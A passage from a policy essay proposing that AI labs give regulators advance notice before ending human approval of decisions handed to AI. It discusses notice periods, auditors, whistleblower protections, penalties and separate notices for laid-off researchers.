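A lab that wanted AI to start its training runs on 1 June 2027 would have to give notice by 2 April under a 60-day rule. Some of the notice would be out of date by the time the change took effect. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months, according to IFP. At that rate it grows by about 22 percent in 60 days, and at twice that rate by nearly 50 percent. AI's share of research at the hypothetical lab would rise by about eight percentage points during the notice period.

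The notice should describe the decision that the lab is handing over to AI, not a particular model. If every new model needed its own 60 days' notice, a lab that replaced its internal model monthly would have two newer ones by the time it could use the first. The lab would either run its research on old models or ignore the rule. Instead, it could give one notice for each decision and send a short update when a much stronger model takes over.

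If removing the approval step would let the lab do 20 percent more research, waiting 60 days to remove it means losing about 12 days' worth of research at the current pace. During the wait, the AI can make its choices while people still approve them, and the lab can record where the two disagree. That record is good evidence of whether the change is safe, and a careful lab would want it even if no notice were required.

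Sixty days may also be longer than officials need. Congress chose that period to give workers time to find a job, while a regulator needs time to read the notice, question the lab and send an inspector. Thirty days would probably be enough if the regulator could then stop the change, and a regulator that can only receive reports would gain little from a second month. ARI proposes letting senior officials stop a change in an emergency, through an order that lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court.

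A fixed notice period would fail in the most extreme case IFP describes, where major advances come every week or every day, because even 30 days would span at least four of them. The lab would instead have to stop the handover when its tests gave an unexpected result, and the notice could state which results would make it stop.

Some changes will be unplanned. For example, reviewers may fall behind, and the lab may discover that nobody has read most of the AI's work for a month. The lab can't give advance notice of such a change, so ARI's deadline of four business days after discovery fits these cases better.

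### Checking the notice and punishing silence

The White House accord will give each signatory an outside auditor, who could compare approval records with the notice. The companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Auditors also have a reason not to upset a lab that chooses and pays them. ARI would reduce that problem by paying auditors through a fund run by the regulator, rotating examiners, and capping the share of an auditor's income that comes from one lab.

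Staff may realize before any auditor does that an approval step has become a formality, though automation leaves fewer people in a position to notice. SB 53 protects some employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large labs to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. But the protection covers only people whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude ordinary researchers. New York's law has no equivalent, according to Kwon and Casper.

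A notice duty would give whistleblowers something definite to report. Under present law, a researcher who sees the lab remove human approval has to judge whether this creates a catastrophic danger. If the law required notice, the researcher would only need to know that the lab had made the change without giving notice. Whistleblower protection would have to cover all research staff, including contractors.

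Penalties under the existing laws are small for companies of this size. In New York, only the attorney general can sue, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover. A firm that dismissed 120 support workers earning $1,000 a week without notice would owe about $1 million in back pay.

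Kwon and Casper suggest fines that rise with revenue, limits on releasing models to the public until the lab complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly mislead regulators. Under Canada's technology rules, the labour board can stop a change that an employer made without notice, and a regulator could likewise order a lab to restore human approval until the notice period had run. That would remove most of the benefit of staying silent. ARI adds that no lab should face a penalty merely for a truthful report. Otherwise the most open lab would be the easiest to punish, just as employers fear being punished for admitting to AI layoffs.

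### What laid-off researchers need

A researcher who loses a job to AI needs much the same help as a support worker who does, though the researcher usually has more savings and better prospects. The WARN Act and SB 951 already provide some of that help. A laid-off researcher and a safety regulator would each get little from a notice designed for the other.

| | Notice to laid-off researchers | Notice for public oversight |
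|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A large enough job cut | A plan to end human approval of a named decision |
| Recipient | Each worker, and the offices that help people find jobs | A regulator with technical staff, with a short public statement |
| Contents | Last day, contact, tasks that AI will take over | Decisions handed over, test results, how to reverse the change |
| Timing | 60 days before the jobs end | 30 to 60 days before the change |
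| Remedy | Back pay | Restored human approval, and fines |

A law with only one trigger would serve one group badly. If layoffs triggered the safety notice, the hypothetical lab would never send one. If the end of human approval triggered the workers' notice, the lab might warn 4,000 people about job cuts it had no plans to make.

The two systems could still share information easily. If a lab files a notice under SB 951 stating that AI is replacing 60 of its researchers, California's Employment Development Department could send a copy to the Office of Emergency Services, which could compare it with the lab's latest summary of internal risks. The researchers are also useful witnesses, because they know which checks they used to perform. Many employers offer severance in return for a signed agreement, and a lab could use one to keep departing staff quiet. SB 53 bars contracts that stop covered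 employees from reporting serious dangers to the authorities, but a researcher outside that group could still agree to stay silent in exchange for severance.
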